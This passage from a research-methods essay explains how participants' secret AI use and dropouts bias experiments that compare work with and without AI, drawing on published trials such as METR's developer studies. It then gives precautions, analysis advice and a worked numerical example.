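Judges destroyed more of a worker's bonus when the worker only claimed not to have used the LLM than when this was verified. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to suspicion, since a judge can't rule out that the claim is false. The experiment doesn't show that any of these claims were false, and the extra punishment fell on honest workers as well as any liars.

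This penalty for an unverified denial was statistically significant but small, at less than 2p of a £1 bonus. Admitting AI use cost workers much more. A worker who used the LLM on all five pictures lost about 32p if they admitted it and about 12p if they denied it. Lying therefore saved about 20p, a fifth of the bonus, and the judges' suspicion did little to reduce this gain.

The workers had broken no rule, because the researchers had offered them the LLM. This matters for journals, which often assume that authors will disclose AI use if it is permitted. If readers and reviewers react like these judges, an author who discloses permitted help is worse off than one who says nothing. Counting emojis is very different from writing a paper, though, and reviewers may care more about whether the results are correct than about how much effort the author made. The judges also saw claims of no use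 next to admissions of heavy use, which may have made them more suspicious than a journal's readers would be.

Judges who regularly used LLMs themselves increased their punishment less as a worker's use rose. If that holds elsewhere, people should be punished less for admitting AI use as more people use it. Imas also expects the shame to fade fairly soon, because he thinks teachers will redesign their classes around where students should and shouldn't use AI. This happened with calculators, which nobody is embarrassed to use where they are allowed.

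## How should a study that needs unaided writing be designed and reported?

Participants who secretly use AI when they should be working without it can make AI look less useful than it is. In the usual design, researchers randomly assign people to write with or without AI, then compare the two groups' average scores. Suppose AI raises a writer's score by E points, and a share c of the no-AI group uses it anyway and gains just as much. The no-AI average then rises by c × E, and the difference between the groups shrinks:

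$$\text{measured effect} = E - cE = (1-c)\,E$$

In the 2023 experiment with medical abstracts, an estimated 24% of workers used an LLM after being directly asked not to. At that rate, a true gain of 10 points would look like 7.6, and the study would need about 73% more participants to detect it, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect (1/0.76² = 1.73).

People who break the rule may gain less than the AI group, for example because they use a chatbot for only one paragraph. If they gain a fraction g of what the AI group gains, the measured effect is (1 − cg) × E. With g at one half, the 10-point effect would be measured as 8.8 points.

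People who break a no-AI rule may gain more from AI than those who follow it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve in writing, with or without a chatbot. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.834 among more educated ones. In a study with equal numbers of both, AI use by 24% of the control group would shrink the measured average effect by 29% if only less educated people broke the rule, and by 19% if only more educated people did.

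Dropouts can cause the opposite error. Suppose people average 50 points without AI and 60 with it, and the strongest fifth of the no-AI group, who would have averaged 70, quit rather than work without it. The remaining members average 45, so AI appears to add 15 points instead of 10.

| What happens in the no-AI group | Measured effect (true effect: 10) |
|---|---|
| Everyone works without AI | 10 |
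| 24% use AI and gain as much as the AI group | 7.6 |
| 24% use AI and gain half as much | 8.8 |
| The ablest fifth quit | 15 |
| The ablest fifth quit, and 24% of the rest use AI | 12.6 |

The 12.6 in the last row is closer to the truth than 15 only because two errors partly cancel. A researcher who sees only one number can't tell which errors affected it, so a study has to record both AI use and dropouts.

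### People who won't work without AI

People who drop out before random assignment are missing from both groups, so the comparison stays fair but applies only to people willing to work without AI. The clearest example of this comes from software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. With early-2025 tools, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

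The developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labeled some of the recordings by hand. They found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks (about 6%), and at least one case seemed accidental. When AI was available, developers did not use it in 16.4% of the recordings. The share of tasks on which developers used AI therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the two conditions, instead of 100. Dividing the measured 19% slowdown by 0.78 suggests that AI slowed the tasks it was used on by about 24%, if it had the same effect on all of them. Imperfect compliance probably reduced the measured slowdown and is very unlikely to have caused it.

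The same design worked much less well a few months later. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, paying 57 developers $50 an hour. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

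METR estimates that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time, but the interval runs from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For new recruits, the estimate is a 4% saving. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the tasks and developers missing from the study are those that AI would have helped most. It learned about this problem by asking developers, since screen recordings can't capture tasks that were never submitted.

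METR is considering several replacement designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks for everyone, and assigning each developer to one condition throughout. The last option stops developers from holding back particular tasks but gives AI enthusiasts more reason to refuse the whole study. Fixed tasks suit writing research because participants assigned a topic can't hold back a harder one to write with ChatGPT.

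### How studies have kept people away from AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with unusually strict controls, run in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory procedures used to produce viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs, and both groups came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked on the study's laptops and phones. For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and the two groups worked in separate rooms.

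In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted using AI tools for the study, each in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them changed no conclusion. If all four had used AI in a full quarter of their sessions, those sessions would make up about 1.3% of the group's working time. The true figure may be higher, because the survey relied on participants admitting that they broke a rule, but the network block makes heavy use in the laboratory unlikely.

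Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) relied mostly on trust in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They gave researchers in natural language processing ten days to write one research proposal each at home, with an honor code statement asking them not to use any AI tools. The study team read all 50 proposals and removed one that essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract, but still paid the participant who wrote it. The paper's account of quality control doesn't estimate how many of the other participants used AI.

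Reviewers who didn't know the source of the proposals rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, by 5.64 to 4.84 out of 10. If a fifth of the "human" ideas had come from an LLM and were as novel as the AI ideas, the unaided experts would have averaged 4.64, and contamination would have reduced the gap from 1.0 to 0.8. But the researchers' system generated 4,000 ideas per topic and kept the best, while an expert in a hurry might submit a chatbot's first suggestion. If such ideas were less novel than the experts' own, contamination would have exaggerated the gap.

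Si and colleagues had an LLM rewrite every proposal in the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognize the human ones. This is a sensible way to compare ideas, but a detector could then check only the original proposals for AI wording, so a study that uses this method should scan and keep them. A detector would still miss an expert who took the idea from a chatbot and wrote it up alone, which is the kind of contamination that matters most when a study compares ideas.

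Online writing studies fall between these extremes. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, the privacy study that blocked pasting, also let participants decline its pledge. In the pledge, the researchers named ChatGPT and Claude, explained that AI answers would spoil the data, and told participants who were unsure to do their best or say why. They didn't mention grammar tools, so someone who used Grammarly could believe they had kept the promise. The researchers didn't screen the answers for AI text because they considered no method foolproof. That reasoning is weak, since an imperfect detector can still estimate how much AI text a group of answers contains.

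In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) told 54 Prolific participants not to use outside LLMs while writing about a short story. They then checked pasted text and completion times by hand and removed the 7 people (13%) who had used outside tools.

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) describes an experiment with more elaborate technical barriers. The website blocked copying and pasting on the task pages and intercepted keyboard shortcuts for screenshots. It ended the session after three screenshot attempts, and the researchers discarded that person's data. It let participants paste where they wrote their answers, but recorded the length of each paste. A participant could still photograph the screen with a phone.

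### What each precaution costs

| Precaution | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions on the study's devices | Rooms, staff, equipment, and usually a small local sample | Preparation at home, a hidden phone |
| Explicit wording of the ban | Almost nothing | People who understand the rule and break it |
| Pledge | A few seconds each, plus the people who decline | People who agree to anything |
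| Logging keystrokes and pastes | Programming, consent and privacy protection | Retyping, ideas from another device |
| Detector with a threshold fixed in advance | Well under a dollar per text | Light rewording, borrowed ideas, very short answers |
| Amnesty for admissions | Paying for texts the study may not be able to use | People who are ashamed or don't trust the promise |
| Pay that doesn't reward speed | A larger budget, or a way to check time worked | People who want to avoid effort rather than save time |

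Every study should use explicit wording because it takes little effort, but researchers first have to decide what they mean by AI. Becker and colleagues banned autocomplete tools that run on LLMs but allowed search engines, even though these sometimes use AI. Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries in search results. Either choice can work, but a participant told only "don't use AI" has to guess whether the summary at the top of a Google search counts.

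Before random assignment, all participants should pledge to follow the rules of whichever group they land in. Anyone who refuses is then excluded before the groups are formed. Hong and colleagues similarly turned away anyone who refused random assignment or the study's rules. If only the no-AI group sees the pledge, only that group loses the people who refuse, and the groups are no longer comparable. Oaths seem to work best just before the temptation, so the no-AI group should also see a short reminder on the writing page.

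An amnesty question asks about AI use after the task and promises that the answer won't affect payment. It should list the kinds of use separately, because someone who denies "using AI" may readily admit that it translated a sentence. Researchers also have to avoid exclusion rules that remove people for answering honestly. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study of logic puzzles that excluded 8 participants whose self-reported AI use didn't match the log. If a log covers only the study's own chatbot, that rule would exclude someone who secretly used ChatGPT and admitted it, but keep someone who did the same and lied.

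Flat pay for a finished text rewards speed. Si and colleagues paid $300 for proposals that took 5.5 hours on average, or about $55 an hour. An expert who had an LLM do the work in half an hour would have earned $600 an hour. Si and colleagues also offered $1,000 for each of the five best-rated ideas, which rewards careful work but could tempt someone who thinks an LLM has better ideas to use one. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, which removes the reward for speed, but this is only possible when somebody can see the participants working. Online, a fixed session length has roughly the same effect, since finishing early earns nothing extra.

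For an ordinary online study, a specific ban, a pledge, a paste log and an amnesty question cost little, and each catches or deters some people the others don't. Supervision is worth paying for when a few percent of contamination would change the conclusion, or when participants have a lot to gain from cheating.

### Why removing suspected AI users can bias a sample

Researchers who find AI text in their no-AI group usually delete it. In an experiment, this can bias the comparison, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only as long as everyone stays in them. The AI group also contains people who would have broken the ban, but nobody can identify them because they were allowed to use AI. Deleting rule-breakers from only the no-AI group leaves a more obedient group, and perhaps a more able or motivated one, to compare with a complete AI group.

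Deleting flagged responses also biases the sample. It removes mostly whole pasted answers, so participants who cheated more carefully stay in, and any false flags remove honest writers with a particular style.

The bias is worst when the study is about AI. Welzel and Vincent studied how far AI suggestions influence what people write. They removed the 7 people who used outside tools, with good reason, since text from another chatbot could resemble the study's own suggestions and distort their measure. But those 7 may also have been among the participants most inclined to rely on AI, which was the subject of the study.

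Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, asked avid readers recruited on Reddit for their opinions of AI-assisted writing. Two researchers independently looked for answers that used ChatGPT's typical bullet-point style or closely matched chatbots' replies to the same questions. The team removed 7 participants and recruited more, ending with 30.

Without those 7, the average rating of whether AI-assisted writing is a writer's authentic work fell from 3.70 to 3.30 out of 5, and it was 3.44 after the second round of recruitment. The drop would be expected if people who have a chatbot answer a survey also think better of AI writing. However, interest in reading such work rose from 3.58 to 3.76 after the deletion, and with so few people both changes could be chance. Readers can judge this only because Hwang and colleagues published the averages for all three samples.

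Excluding people for something measured before the treatment is much safer. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that excluded participants who couldn't solve any of three simple fraction problems in a pretest, which removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. Similar rates are reassuring, though they don't prove that the rule removed the same kinds of people from each group. A rule about AI text can't pass this check, because it applies to only one group.

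The main analysis should therefore include everyone in the group they were assigned to, and a second analysis should apply the deletions. Hong and colleagues reported both kinds of analysis, with the second leaving out people who missed too many sessions. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Reporting only the second analysis would have made the result seem much more certain. A committee that didn't know who was in which group decided who had attended enough, so the researchers couldn't choose the sample that suited them.

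*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on whether AI models help with chemical and biological threats, states that evaluators should report what they did about contamination, though they usually can't prevent every form of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists secret AI use in control groups among the main threats to such trials. It recommends monitoring compliance, reporting intervals rather than only whether a result is statistically significant, and testing how much the result depends on the analysts' assumptions.

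### From a pledge to a final estimate

This study is invented, so the true answer is known. Researchers want to know how much AI improves 400-word summaries of a research paper. Graders will score each summary from 0 to 100 without knowing whether its writer had AI. In advance, the researchers register the detector's version, its threshold, and their planned analyses.

The researchers invite 430 people to a 40-minute session with fixed pay. Everyone sees this pledge: "If I am in the no-AI group, I will write without ChatGPT, Grammarly or any other AI tool, including for ideas and rewording." Thirty decline and leave. The researchers randomly assign the remaining 400, half to each group, and everyone assigned finishes.

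On test summaries of the same length, the detector caught 90% of AI-written texts and flagged 1% of human ones. In the no-AI group, it flagged 29 of 200 summaries, or 14.5%. The usual correction for a detector's errors, (14.5 − 1)/(90 − 1), gives an estimate that about 15% of the group, or 30 people, used AI. Of the flagged writers, 24 had a long paste in the paste log, which supports the estimate, but only 12 people admitted using AI.

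The AI group averages 67.75 points and the no-AI group 59.25, so the difference is 8.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, the 95% interval runs from 5.6 to 11.4. The researchers then report three more estimates beside it:

| Analysis | Estimated effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 8.5 | None about who used AI, but this compares AI with a ban that some people broke |
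| Without the 29 flagged writers | 7.8 | Flagged writers are like everyone else |
| Corrected for 15% contamination | 10.0 | Rule-breakers gained as much as the AI group |
| Corrected, with half the gain | 9.2 | Rule-breakers gained half as much |

Deleting the flagged texts moved the estimate further from the true effect of 10, because the rule-breakers in this example were weaker writers. They would have scored 45 without AI, against 60 for everyone else, and AI raised them only to 55. Deleting them raised the no-AI average to 59.9, while similar writers in the AI group stayed in. If the rule-breakers had been strong writers who would have scored 70 unaided, the same deletion would have given an estimate of 11.1, which is too high. Researchers can't observe how well the rule-breakers would have written unaided, although a short writing test before assignment would help.

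The correction has to divide both the measured effect and its interval by 0.85, which widens the interval to between 6.5 and 13.5. This kind of correction therefore can't turn an inconclusive result into a significant one. With 29 flags among 200 people, the contamination rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 21%, which would put the corrected estimate between 9.4 and 10.7. This uncertainty matters less here than the ordinary variation in scores.

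The headline estimate should be 8.5, because it rests on the random assignment alone, with 10.0 next to it and its assumption stated. Readers also need the wording of the pledge and separate counts of the people who declined it, pasted text, were flagged, and admitted using AI. They can then redo the correction if they believe, for instance, that another 10% of the group had AI polish their drafts. If polishing gave half the full gain, the contamination would be equivalent to 20% of the group getting the full gain, and the corrected estimate would rise from 10.0 to 10.6.
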